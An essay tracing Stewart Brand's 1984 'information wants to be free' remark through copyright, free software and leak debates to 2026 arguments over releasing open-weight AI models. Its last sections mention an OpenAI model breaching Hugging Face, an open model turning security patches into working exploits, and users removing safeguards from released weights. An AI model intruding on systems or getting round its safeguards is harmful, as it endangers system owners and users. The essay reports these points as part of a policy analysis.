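# "Information wants to be free": the saying and its use in arguments over open AI models and dangerous knowledge

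## What Stewart Brand said in 1984 and what he meant

In November 1984, Stewart Brand, the founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, told a room of programmers that information wants to be expensive because it can be worth a great deal to the person who gets it. He said it also wants to be free, because copying it and passing it on keeps getting cheaper. Brand was describing two opposing pressures, but "Information wants to be free" became a slogan on its own, and people now use it to make several quite different claims.

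### The session

Brand and a few colleagues had organised the first Hackers Conference at a former army camp on the Marin Headlands, just north of San Francisco. The 125 or so people who came used "hacker" to mean a devoted, inventive programmer, and they resented that newspapers used it for people who break into computers.

The journalist Steven Levy's book *Hackers: Heroes of the Computer Revolution* (1984) had prompted the gathering. It set down six tenets of a "hacker ethic", a code that Levy thought programmers at MIT had followed since the late 1950s without writing it out. The second was "All information should be free." Levy's argument for it is practical and has little to do with price. People cannot fix a thing if they cannot see how it works, and sharing programs saves them from writing the same ones again. The TX-0, an early computer at MIT, came with almost no software, so its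 users wrote their own tools and kept them in a drawer by the console, where anybody could take the best version and improve it.

Levy chaired a morning's discussion of the ethic, and *How the Information Economy Is Being Created and Shaped* (Brand, 1985) includes a transcript that Brand edited "only-mildly". By the time Brand spoke, the discussion had moved from what hackers are to how programmers who share their work can also make a living. Richard Greenblatt of MIT wanted everyone to be able to read a program's source code, the text that programmers write, under a licence that still earned its programmers some royalties. Robert Woodhead, co-writer of the game *Wizardry*, would give anyone his programming tools but let nobody alter the finished game because, he said, "that's my soul in that product".

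Then Bob Wallace described his business. He had written PC-WRITE, a word processor for the IBM PC, and gave it away with its source code. Users could copy the disk for their friends, and Wallace asked those who kept using the program to register and pay. He had little money for advertising and relied on what he called "word of disk". He had no idea how many people would send voluntary payments to a company like Microsoft.

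Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, spoke next. He objected to companies that develop a product, decide it won't sell, and then refuse to let the engineer who built it take it elsewhere, so that nobody ever gets it. "That's a hiding of information, and that is wrong," he said.

Brand replied that he saw a paradox here, which was why Wallace's business interested him. He said that information "wants to be expensive, because it's so valuable", and that the right piece of it, where somebody needs it, can change that person's life. But it also "wants to be free", he said, because the cost of getting it out was "getting lower and lower all the time". He said the two were fighting each other.

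Wozniak answered, "Information should be free but your time should not." Brand responded by asking at what point the market rewards a person's time so richly, or so poorly, that the result becomes "strange." A program that took a month to write might sell a million copies or none, and an hourly wage is a poor guide in either case. A little later, Brand called Wallace's way of doing business the best solution so far.

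### The wording, and the word "wants"

The exchange survives on video in an 85-second Getty Images clip, *Stewart Brand states information wants to be free*. The economist Joshua Gans watched it, found that the familiar wording was slightly off, and published a corrected version on the blog Digitopoly (2015). In the clip, Brand tells Wozniak that "the point you're making" is that information "sort of wants to be expensive", and then says that it "almost wants to be free". Gans thinks the difference only affects who can claim to have said the exact phrase first. That seems right about the economics, but the hedges make Brand sound as if he is trying out a metaphor, and they are missing from a transcript he edited.

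Thirty years later, Levy asked Brand about the remark for Backchannel's *"Hackers" and "Information Wants to Be Free"* (2014). Brand confirmed that he had been "riffing" on Levy's tenet, "only starting with Steve's case for expensive". Wozniak's complaint in the transcript is an odd case for information being expensive, since it concerns a program that nobody can buy. Perhaps Brand took it to show the owner's reluctance to part with something that might be worth money.

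Levy's tenet, with its "should", is advice about how people ought to behave. Brand's riff changed the verb to "wants" and described a tendency, which he attributed to copying getting cheaper. A person could accept Brand's claim and still think that a particular piece of information ought to stay locked up.

The obvious objection to the saying is that information doesn't want anything. An interviewer for Big Think's *What Does Information Really Want?* raised this with Brand in 2009, citing the writer Malcolm Gladwell. Brand conceded that "want" was not technically precise but defended it as the kind of thing writers do. He thought people remember the phrase because it makes the process seem willed, "a kind of determinism", and so invites a second thought, though many people have accepted the determinism without giving it one.

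### The economics

The metaphor rests on the fact that the first copy of a program, a film or a book takes a lot of work to make, while each further copy takes very little. Economists call the cost of making one more copy the marginal cost. If the first copy costs *F*, each further copy costs *c*, and the producer makes *n* copies, then the average cost of a copy is roughly *F/n + c*. Suppose a program costs $100,000 to write and $2 to put on a disk. The average cost is $102 over a thousand copies and $3 over a hundred thousand, but the marginal cost is $2 in both cases.

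Anyone who gets hold of a copy can make more at $2 each and sell them for $3, or give them away, without having spent the $100,000. The author, who did spend it, can't charge so little and still recover the money unless sales are enormous. Andrew Fluegelman, who distributed his communications program PC-TALK much as Wallace distributed PC-WRITE, explained the problem to the conference by comparing programs with cars. People pay thousands of dollars for a car because it sits behind a dealer's fence and needs a key, but nothing similar protects a finished program. He had given up on copy protection before he started because he expected "some kid in San Diego" to break it on the first night.

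Three years later, in *The Media Lab*, his book about a research laboratory at MIT, Brand borrowed a more formal statement of the idea from Benjamin Compaine of Harvard. A television broadcast costs the station the same whether one household or 21 million tune in, whereas every orange costs something to grow and adds weight to the shipment. A newspaper combines the two kinds of good, since its paper and ink are like the oranges and its news is like the broadcast. Thomas Jefferson had expressed the underlying idea in 1813, when he wrote that "he who lights his taper at mine, receives light without darkening me". *Information Wants to be Free* (Clarke, 2000) reprints the passage among the possible ancestors of the phrase.

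The "expensive" half rests on the value of information to the person who receives it, which varies greatly. A stock tip is worth a fortune to one reader and nothing to another, or to the same reader a day later. The price of the medium may bear little relation to this value. In Brand's example, a Kodak laboratory ruins a roll of film with your priceless pictures of a tidal wave, and Kodak apologises and gives you a new roll. He also noticed that buyers can judge information only after they have it, which makes them reluctant to pay for its quality in advance. They will pay for a source they have learned to trust, and he thought this was why subscriptions work.

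Wallace's figures illustrate both halves of Brand's remark in one small firm. He had sold 6,400 disks at $10 each, for $64,000, and about 1,700 people had registered at $75 each, for another $127,500. That made $191,500 in total. He had also sold a couple of thousand copies through hardware makers, and he expected to gross about $225,000 that year. The sales counts are running totals, so they need not match the annual figure exactly. The business was supporting two people and about to take on a third.

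About two-thirds of that $191,500 came from registrations by people who already had a working copy. Their $75 bought telephone support, a bound manual and the next version of the program. Wallace also paid $25 to any registered user whose copy led somebody else to register. So the program cost users almost nothing, consistent with the "free" half of Brand's remark, and the money came from what they couldn't get by copying a friend's disk. Much of that was somebody's time, which was Wozniak's point. Fluegelman said that more than half of his spending went on people answering the phone.

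Kevin Kelly, who had the idea for the conference, later generalized this in Edge's *Better Than Free*, arguing that copies lose their value when they become superabundant, while things that can't be copied become scarce and valuable. The limits of this rule as a way to make a living were already visible in 1984. Fluegelman guessed that about a tenth of PC-TALK's users had paid. When a programmer from Xerox asked whether everyone in the room could support themselves this way, Fluegelman said he really didn't know.

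### What the room disagreed about

People at the conference disagreed about what followed from copying being cheap, which nobody seems to have disputed, and several rejected the tenet outright. Mark Miller, who was working on the hypertext project Xanadu, considered himself a hacker and had always thought intellectual property a good idea. He resented Levy's book for, as he saw it, making hackers into opponents of intellectual property. Levy answered with the example of *Spacewar*, the game that Steve Russell wrote at MIT in the early 1960s. Russell left the program in a drawer, others improved it, and everyone got a better game. But Levy added that only about fifty of the machines that could run it ever existed, so Russell had no sales to give up. This small market rather weakens the example as a guide to one with millions of customers.

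Bill Atkinson's case is harder to fit into Brand's scheme. While writing QuickDraw, the Apple Macintosh's graphics software, he found some algorithms he had never seen before. He would have loved to tell people about them, but he kept quiet because they gave the Macintosh an advantage over IBM's machines, and he wanted Apple to still be around in twenty years. "It's not money for me," he said, and the room applauded. The marginal cost of publishing the algorithms would have been almost nothing, but Apple would have lost its advantage over IBM. Brand's "expensive" half is about how much information is worth to the person who receives it, while Atkinson was worried about how much it would be worth to a competitor.

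Wozniak, Apple's co-founder, disagreed with this. He said that the world as a whole would have more if IBM got the algorithms, and that the real motive for secrecy was to make as much money as possible. But a few minutes later he argued that the prospect of money also benefits the world, because it inspires people to build incredible things. Brian Harvey, who had worked at MIT and Atari, opposed all ownership of software. He estimated that 90 per cent of his version of the programming language Logo was his own work, but said he could have written none of it without the languages, tools and machines that other people had made first.

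### How Brand restated it

Brand returned to the phrase in *The Media Lab* in 1987, this time putting "free" first. He reproduces the passage in his short account of the phrase, the Long Now Foundation's *The history of "information wants to be free"*. He wrote that information had become cheap to "distribute, copy, and recombine" and could be "immeasurably valuable to the recipient". In 1984 he had spoken only of getting information out, not of recombining it. He also predicted that the tension would not go away and that arguments over price, copyright and the morality of casual copying would go on without end, because "each round of new devices makes the tension worse, not better".

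Nine pages later, the same book has a section headed "Information Wants to Be (Politically) Free". There Brand writes about censorship and state control of the media, including the First Amendment, locked photocopiers in the Soviet Union and dissidents in Poland who were making their own videocassettes. None of that follows from a falling marginal cost, so the meaning of "free" began to shift early, in Brand's own writing.

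In talks over the next two years, Brand used a third version of the saying, including at a national conference on computer security. According to the Long Now Foundation page, he told that audience that anyone who clings "blindly to the expensive part of the paradox" misses what is going on in the free part, which smart security people, like smart marketers, quietly follow. He was telling them to expect pressure on whatever they guarded, but he wasn't telling them to stop guarding it.

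By 2009 the slogan had become a stock excuse for copying other people's work, and Brand complained to Siklos (2009), in *Information wants to be free … and expensive*, that people often misread it. He said the contest between free and expensive "never stabilizes" because technology keeps changing. He was blunter with Big Think, saying that people are wrong to predict either that everything will be free or that everything will be expensive. He recalled hearing that China could never regulate the internet, which it then did.

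Brand still had preferences. On copyright, he told Hogge (2011), in *Interview with Stewart Brand*, "I'm one with freeing that stuff up". In the same conversation he found a company's patent on a weedkiller reasonable but its patents on basic research techniques intolerable, because they stopped other people from doing research. He judged each restriction by its effects, and could not have distinguished the two kinds of patent by the falling cost of copying.

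### Two later disputes

Brand's reasoning now appears in an argument over model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the training data and code are public. Others keep their models closed by withholding the weights and offering the model only as a service.

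The other argument is about information hazards, or infohazards, which are risks that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A biologist who finds a way to make a virus more dangerous has to decide whether to publish it, and may hear that the information will get out anyway.

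## The different claims people make with the slogan

Within about a decade, people were quoting Brand's remark without its "expensive" half. In 1994 John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, quoted "Information wants to be free" by itself and praised it for recognising "the natural desire of secrets to be told". In April 1997 the writer Jon Katz called it the "single dominant ethic" of the digital community in Wired. Clarke reprints both passages, along with a 1999 email in which Brand said that he had long since stopped adding to the phrase and that it was living "high wide and handsome on its own". The slogan is still quoted alone, as in Rose (2026), *Tech legend Stewart Brand on Musk, Bezos and his extraordinary life*, a Guardian profile from February that credits Brand with the "now-familiar maxim" and gives only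 the slogan.

The slogan leaves out the other half of Brand's remark and his reason, the falling cost of copying, so readers have to guess what kind of claim it is. Clarke wrote in 1998 that the phrase originally meant that information's natural state is to be available and not protected, which is quite different from Brand's point about costs.

### Four claims and how to tell them apart

People use the slogan to make at least four claims, and each needs its own kind of support.

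| Claim | What it says | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Price claim | The price of information falls towards the cost of copying it | Evidence that buyers can get a copy elsewhere and will accept it in place of the original |
| Leak claim | Information that can be copied cheaply will get out whatever its holder does | Evidence about how many people hold it, how well they guard it and who wants it |
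| Liberty claim | People should be allowed to use, copy and change information they have | An argument that this freedom matters more than whatever the restriction protects |
| Duty claim | A holder of information does wrong by withholding it | A reason why this holder owes this information to these people |

The price and leak claims are forecasts, so evidence can show them to be false. The liberty and duty claims are about how people ought to behave, and evidence about copying can't settle them without some view about what matters.

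When someone uses the slogan in an argument, it helps to ask which claim they need to support, whether their reasons support it, and whether the claim has changed along the way. For example, someone might say that a newspaper should drop its paywall because articles cost nothing to copy and end up on other sites anyway. The cost of copying is relevant to the price claim, and the copies on other sites are relevant to the leak claim, but the speaker has given no argument for the conclusion, which is a duty claim.

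The change is easy to miss because "free" can mean either gratis, without charge, or libre, without restriction on use, copying or modification. A company can give a program away but forbid anyone to alter it, which makes it gratis but not libre. It can also charge for a program and let the buyer copy and rewrite it at will.

### Copying and copyright

The price claim is the closest to what Brand said, although he never expected prices to settle at the cost of making a copy. He told Big Think in 2009 that he had a "pretty profound faith in the market" to find ways of charging for what people value. But he also expected that sellers of expensive information would always feel undermined by free competitors.

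In the copyright disputes, the price claim got mixed up with arguments about what authors deserve. *Intellectual Property and Information Control* describes a faction of hackers and "net surfers" who combined the slogan with the view that intellectual property rights give authors and inventors undue credit. That view may be right, but it is about fairness, so falling prices are no evidence for it. Opponents of free copying confused the issue too. When college students were building music libraries from Napster, the file-sharing service, Metallica's drummer, Lars Ulrich, asked whether journalists, lawyers and plumbers should also work for free. The price claim doesn't apply to plumbing, because its marginal cost isn't close to zero, as a song's is. But Ulrich was right to the extent that somebody has to pay for the first copy of a song.

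The leak claim holds up well for published works. In *It's the Information Economy, Stupid* (2007), Cory Doctorow, a science-fiction novelist who campaigns against restrictive copyright, criticised governments for passing laws to make copying harder, on the assumption that an information economy must depend on selling information. He also explained why copy-protection locks fail. Their makers hoped to stop everyone except a few experts, but ordinary customers with an internet connection and a search engine can download a copy that somebody else has already unlocked.

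The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people hold a copy. If *n* people each have an independent chance *p* of leaking it, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 per cent, that is about 5 per cent for five holders, 63 per cent for a hundred, and almost 100 per cent for a record with a million buyers. Real holders aren't independent, and one careless employer can raise the risk for all of them. Still, the fact that films and albums leak is weak evidence that a secret kept by five people will.

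The cypherpunks, activists who promoted encryption as a defence against governments and companies, drew different conclusions from the leak claim. Some concluded that copyright and patents could not last. Eric Hughes held a strong version of the claim and saw it as a reason to keep secrets better. In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (1993), he wrote that information "longs to be free" as a warning that organisations will pass on what they know about people, so people who want privacy have to protect it themselves.

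### Stallman's version

Richard Stallman, who founded the Free Software Foundation, makes the liberty claim. When Denning asked him, for *Concerning Hackers Who Break into Computer Systems* (1990), what he meant by saying that information should be free, he said he was "not referring to price" but to the freedom to copy information and adapt it to one's own uses. He limited this to "generally useful" information, which excluded confidential facts about individuals and credit card details. He reasoned that passing on useful information makes humanity wealthier, regardless of who sends or receives it.

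In *Why Software Should Be Free*, Stallman imagines two people who meet, one of whom has a program that the other would like to copy, and asks whether they or the program's owner should decide if they can. He thinks developers usually answer by asking what would maximise developers' profits, and he rejects that as the test. In *Why Software Should Not Have Owners*, he argues that when making copies took a printing press, copyright restricted publishers but took nothing from ordinary readers, who couldn't have printed a book anyway. Now that computers let everyone make copies, he says, the same law stops ordinary people from doing something they easily could.

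Easy copying matters to Stallman's argument because it increases what the restriction takes away. But he also needs the premise that people's freedom to share outweighs the owner's interest in stopping them, and he argues for that separately.

Stallman's example assumes that one of the two people already has the program, but a company can keep source code from everyone. Siegel (2026), who had the office next to Stallman's at MIT in the 1980s, recalls his position as being that source code should be free for everyone to use, learn from and improve. People can't do that with code they have never seen, so Stallman needs a duty claim, that the developer must release the code, as well as a liberty claim, that users may do these things with it.

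Denning also talked to nine hackers, aged 17 to 28, from circles that broke into computer systems. They accepted that some systems should stay closed and that personal information should stay confidential. They wanted the public to know how security technology worked, including DES, then a standard encryption method, but didn't demand access to the data it protected. Some thought it unethical to give passwords to people who might do damage.

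### The Manning chats

In May 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, told a former hacker named Adrian Lamo in online chats that she had given WikiLeaks classified material, including 260,000 diplomatic cables. Lamo told the authorities and gave the logs to Wired, which published about a quarter of them. In Wired's *'I Can't Believe What I'm Confessing to You'* (2010), Manning says that someone more malicious could have sold the material to Russia or China. When Lamo asked why she hadn't, she replied that it was public data, that it belonged in the public domain and that "information should be free". She said that another state would only use the material to get an edge, but that releasing it openly should benefit the public.

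This is a claim about duty, and its "should" comes from Levy's tenet, not from Brand. Manning justified it to Lamo by saying that people cannot make informed decisions as a public without information.

The chats also contain plenty that could support a leak claim. Manning described weak servers, weak logging and a workplace where everyone carried music discs in and out, so nobody noticed when she erased one labelled "Lady Gaga" and filled it with files. She didn't offer any of this as a justification. When Lamo agreed that it sounded bad for the military, she said it should be better.

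Her argument is easier to accept for the video of a 2007 helicopter attack in Baghdad than for the cables. She had watched the video, traced its date and place, and thought about it for weeks before sending it. But she said that no one person could read all quarter-million cables, so the case for disclosing most of them had to rest on the kind of document they were rather than on their contents.

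### Doctorow's objection

Doctorow dislikes the slogan. Guntzel (2010), in *Why 'Information Wants to be Free' Is a Lazy Argument*, reported Doctorow's insistence that the free-culture movement had never made it a rallying cry. He complained that it let the film industry portray people who wanted a free network as people who wanted free films. He preferred "People want to be free". In a lecture that Margaret Harris covered for Physics World, he joked that he had spent a holiday weekend with Information, and that it really wanted people to stop anthropomorphizing it.

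The argument behind the joke is that stopping people from copying a file requires controlling what their computers do, and computers now run cars and pacemakers. Doctorow told the audience that software locks make it harder to find out what those machines are doing, and that he would scrap the locks even if he had to give up writing and get "a real job". Steadman's review of Doctorow's book *Information Doesn't Want to Be Free* picks out the related point that systems for enforcing copyright are also tools for censorship. Google already had a system for removing links to pirated material when a European court ordered it to remove links about individuals.

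This is a much better liberty claim than the slogan because it makes clear who loses what. It applies to restrictions on what people can do with their own machines, but applies less to an author's choice not to publish a manuscript.

The legal scholar James Boyle partly defends the personification in a note to *The Public Domain* (2008). He observes that people may find "information wants to be free" simplistic but understand it, whereas "housing wants to be free" would baffle them. He thinks this is because people regard access to information as vital to both markets and democracy, and so distrust barriers to it in a way they don't always with other goods. That seems a fair account of why the slogan appeals to people, though it leaves open whether the distrust is justified in a given case.

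### From "will spread" to "should spread"

The most common slide is from the leak claim, that the information will get out, to one of the moral claims, that its holder should release it. Merges (2008), in *The Concept of Property in the Digital Era*, defends property rights against what he calls "digital determinism". Himma (2005), in *Abundance, Rights, and Interests*, criticises a related inference. Some people conclude that owning a song or an idea is illegitimate because everyone can use it at once without using it up. Himma replies that abundance can't establish this by itself, since other people's interests in the work still count.

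A forecast that information will get out can still matter to the decision to release it. Keeping one more copy locked up achieves little if the information is already on thousands of computers, but a delay can be valuable if it has yet to spread. Bill Atkinson could have been sure that IBM would work out his graphics algorithms within two years and still have had a good reason to keep quiet, because Apple would have had them to itself until then. So the argument for release must also show that the delay is worth less than what early release would bring.

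The claim that information is bound to leak is also odd when it comes from the person who holds the information. If the holder publishes it for that reason, nobody learns whether it would have leaked otherwise.

### Wagner's case for stronger rights

The law professor R. Polk Wagner agrees that information is hard to contain but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the slogan's usual users. In *Information Wants to Be Free* (2003), he argues that stronger rights over creations may increase the amount of open information. He reasons that stronger rights encourage people to create more, and that even a tightly protected creation adds to what everyone may use because nobody can fully control it.

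Karjala (2007), in *Does Information Beget Information?*, sets out the model behind this. A new work *W* leads to direct derivatives *D*, such as the film of a novel, and to wider spillovers *S*, such as the genre that follows a hit television show. The law leaves open a fraction *a* of the works and *b* of the derivatives, while the spillovers are always open. The open information from one period is therefore

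*O = aW + bD + S*.

Wagner sets *W*, *D* and *S* to 1 each. For existing law, he sets *a* to 0.1 and *b* to 0.4, which gives 1.5 units. Perfect control leaves only the spillovers, or 1 unit, and looser rights give 2. He then assumes that the totals grow over time, and grow faster when creators have more control. After five periods, perfect control has produced 29.6 units, existing law 24 and looser rights 15.4.

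Karjala found that the growth came from the formula for compound interest, which the equation above does not contain. Wagner had assumed that open information grows like money in a bank, at 100 per cent a period under existing law. Karjala objected that new works come from authors, not from existing works, so a single increase in incentives should raise output once, after which output should level off. With Wagner's figures, including his assumption that perfect control raises output by a third and looser rights cut it by a third, existing law yields the most, at 1.5 units a period compared with 1.33 for each alternative.

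The correction invalidates Wagner's numbers, but spillovers still occur. Steam engines led to other rotary machines, and no patent covered every idea that came from them. Stronger rights could increase or reduce the amount of open information, depending on how much more people create in response and how many derivative works those rights prevent. Neither quantity can be inferred from the fact that information is hard to contain.

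### Whose freedom

People who use the slogan to argue for liberty also have to say who gets it. In an October 2026 essay on what open-weight AI can learn from earlier software, Shreeharsh Kelkar argued that the open-source movement set out to free computer users and freed developers instead. In the early decades, users and developers were often the same people. The main users were research labs and other organisations that wrote much of their own software, and manufacturers often gave them source code to work from. AT&T licensed its Unix operating system to universities for $150 to $800, and they could change it as long as they kept the changes in their labs.

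Most people who use computers today can't program, so permission to rewrite the software is of little direct use to them. They may still benefit when someone else uses it to fix a fault or remove a feature that spies on them, but they depend on that person choosing to do it. Companies have their own reasons for contributing to open source, and *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) describes it as having always straddled the ideals of free software and the strategic goals of firms.

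People shared source code as a means to different ends, so Kelkar doesn't call this a betrayal. Kelkar expects the same difficulty among the researchers and developers who hope to build an alternative to the large AI labs, because they agree on open weights but haven't agreed on whose freedom open weights should increase.

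## Judging the saying in arguments over releasing model weights

People who argue about open-weight models seldom quote Brand, even when they reason much as he did. The closest to a direct use is Christian Catalini's 2026 essay *Intelligence wants to be free*. Catalini, who had worked on the cryptocurrency Libra, wrote it because he feared that government approval of AI models would become a way to pick winners. He predicts that intelligence "will want to be free (free as in speech, not as in beer)", which is the libre sense of the word. But his reasons are about power, since he thinks no single company or administration should decide who gets to use the best models. He also admits that people still have to work out how to bring this about, which is in tension with the idea that intelligence will become free on its own.

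Siegel, whom Stallman won over in the 1980s, doesn't quote the slogan but argues from the same history. He recalls that people used to think hiding software kept computers safe, and that open development proved them wrong because programmers all over the world could find and fix the faults. Three weeks after his article, a large part of the industry drew the same parallel, also without using the slogan, in Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. Willison (2026) counted 235 companies among the signatories.

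The immediate cause was Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was weighing sanctions against Chinese labs. Two days before the letter's date, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed late, and Anthropic didn't sign. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Anthropic sells access to closed ones, so neither is neutral. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complained that self-interest on all sides was keeping the discussion shallow.

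### Copying a model and running it

Kimi K3 is a good test of the price claim. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, which are roughly the same thing as its weights, according to *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes. That fits on a drive costing a few hundred dollars, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in a little over six hours.

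An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, gives a rough idea of what the first copy costs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that training it took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, training takes about four million chip-hours and costs about $8 million, not counting staff, data and failed experiments. K3 probably cost more.

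Like Wallace's word processor, a model is expensive to make and cheap to copy, but it is much more expensive to run. If the same chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, just holding K3 takes 35 chips, which cost $70 an hour, or about $600,000 a year. Every answer uses chip time and electricity, so the answers are more like Compaine's oranges than his television broadcast.

Most people therefore pay somebody else to run the model. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists the price of K3's successor as $2 per million tokens (fragments of words) read and $10 per million written. That is half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but the same as the price of GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model from OpenAI.

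Prices have fallen. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a drop of about 60-fold in 45 months in the price of the cheapest model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023. But in August 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek raised its list price for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, though copying the weights hadn't become harder. The price claim is true of the files, but for the use of a model it supports only the weaker forecast that competing hosts will push the price towards the cost of computing.

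### From a leak to a lag

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model, and offered its weights to researchers who applied. Someone soon leaked them. Schneier on Security's *Open-Source LLMs* describes how outsiders immediately began modifying the model and shrank it enough to run on a laptop. In May a Google engineer's internal memo also leaked, titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI" (a moat is a lasting advantage over competitors). Scott Logic's *The Rise of Open Weights* links the memo to the progress open-source developers had made using LLaMA. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Meta at first fought the spread of the weights. But in July it released Llama 2 for anyone to download.

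This supports the leak claim for weights that a company has already given to many outsiders, but it is weaker evidence about weights that few people can copy. Siegel says that closed models leak too, and some may, but a competitor doesn't need the leaked file because it can train and publish its own model that does the same things. So it is more useful to ask how long the holder of a closed model stays ahead than whether the model will leak.

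Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open-weight model's score on a general index and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. Epoch AI has its own general index and a separate one for cyber capabilities, and its *Open-weight models* lists the results by date. Mozilla used data on the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

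| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open behind closed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, averaged since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General capability, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General capability, best American open model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |

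Estimates of the lag differ partly because people measure it on different days. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and its lag has grown by a day every day since. An average over several months smooths this out. The lag also depends on the skill tested, as Epoch AI's two figures show. Open models trailed by about seven months on its test of reasoning about IKEA furniture.

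The choice of test questions also affects the result. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Public questions can end up in training data without any intent to cheat, which could explain the difference. Old tests can't separate the leading models once every good model passes them. SemiAnalysis compared models era by era, using the benchmarks that mattered at the time. Raschka adds that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag is longer than any of these figures.

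A lag of a few months depends on companies spending a great deal of money and then choosing to publish, which makes it different from a slow leak. Scott Alexander makes a related point at the end of Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, without quoting the slogan. He had objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because he and others assumed, before the importance of computing power was clear, that AI would consist of "algorithms that could simply leak". In that case, anyone with a leaked algorithm could have become a leading lab. In fact, people who download a model can use it but lack the computing power to build a better one.

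The need for computing power delays the spread of a given capability more than it prevents it. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best performance of a year or less before. But most of those models are published by companies, which could stop. A developer who says "somebody will release this in four months anyway" is predicting what a few companies will do, quite possibly including the developer's own employer.

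### What a user can do with weights

Weights alone fall short of Catalini's "free as in speech". In the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James tests open-weight models against the freedoms to use, study, modify and share. With the weights, people can run a model on their own machines or choose a company to host it. They can also train it further on their own data without sharing that data with the developer. But without the original training data and code, they can't fully inspect why it gives a particular answer, and they can change it only within limits.

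Steen-James gives the example of Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2, which published the training data along with versions of the model saved at different stages of training. Researchers added new information to the data and watched what the model memorised and forgot, which they could not have done with the weights alone.

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* requires information about the data and the code that produced the weights, as the counterpart of Stallman's source code. Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases met the requirement on data. Siegel describes what people get instead as "magic numbers you can run but cannot explain". The right to use the weights may also have conditions. Epoch AI lists Google's Gemma 4 31B as having open weights with restricted use, so it is gratis to download but only partly libre.

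This doesn't defeat the liberty claim. Someone who runs a model on their own machine doesn't depend on a company that might raise the price, watch what they type or withdraw the service. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* makes this case for activists under authoritarian governments, for whom running a model may matter far more than knowing how it was trained. Alexander thinks a user can truly own an AI only if its weights are open.

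### The case for release

Microsoft and the other signatories ask governments not to restrict open weights prematurely, which is mostly a liberty claim. They don't say that any company must publish its models, and two of them, OpenAI and Google, keep their best models closed. Siegel comes closer to a duty claim when he proposes that AI built with public money should be open by default because the public has paid for it. That reason applies to a university's model but not to Anthropic's.

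Still, the signatories' reasons could persuade a developer that it ought to publish. They argue that open weights let smaller organisations build on advanced models without training their own, and that competition stops the gains from AI from going to only a few people or companies. There is some market evidence for their view. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, since they have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch between models.

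Seven of those eight models were Chinese, which worries some American politicians more than the openness does. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their examples included Airbnb and DoorDash, a signer of the July letter. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, but also wanted more American open models. They object to who made the weights, and none of the four claims has much bearing on that.

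The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach by an OpenAI model. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says that a system which stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Epoch AI has published evidence for this worry about speed. In October 2026 it reported that GLM-5.3, the next version, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

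Last, the signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, while many researchers can examine an open model and develop safeguards for it, just as programmers have found and fixed flaws in open-source software. The comparison works for faults that hurt users, because they have good reason to install the fix. It works badly for misuse, because someone who wants a model's help with a crime has no reason to install a better safeguard, and the developer can't make them.

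### What a developer gives up by releasing

A developer can release a withheld model later but can't take back one it has already released. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) states that "open release of model weights is irreversible", and the signatories of the July letter concede that released weights are beyond the developer's control. People who have the weights can also remove the developer's safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore describes the risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible for models with dangerous capabilities.

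AISI also explains that a few months' delay is useful because defenders with access to closed models can prepare for a new cyber capability before people can get it without safeguards. AISI measured this period at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A developer that publishes early because the capability will spread anyway takes that time away from defenders.

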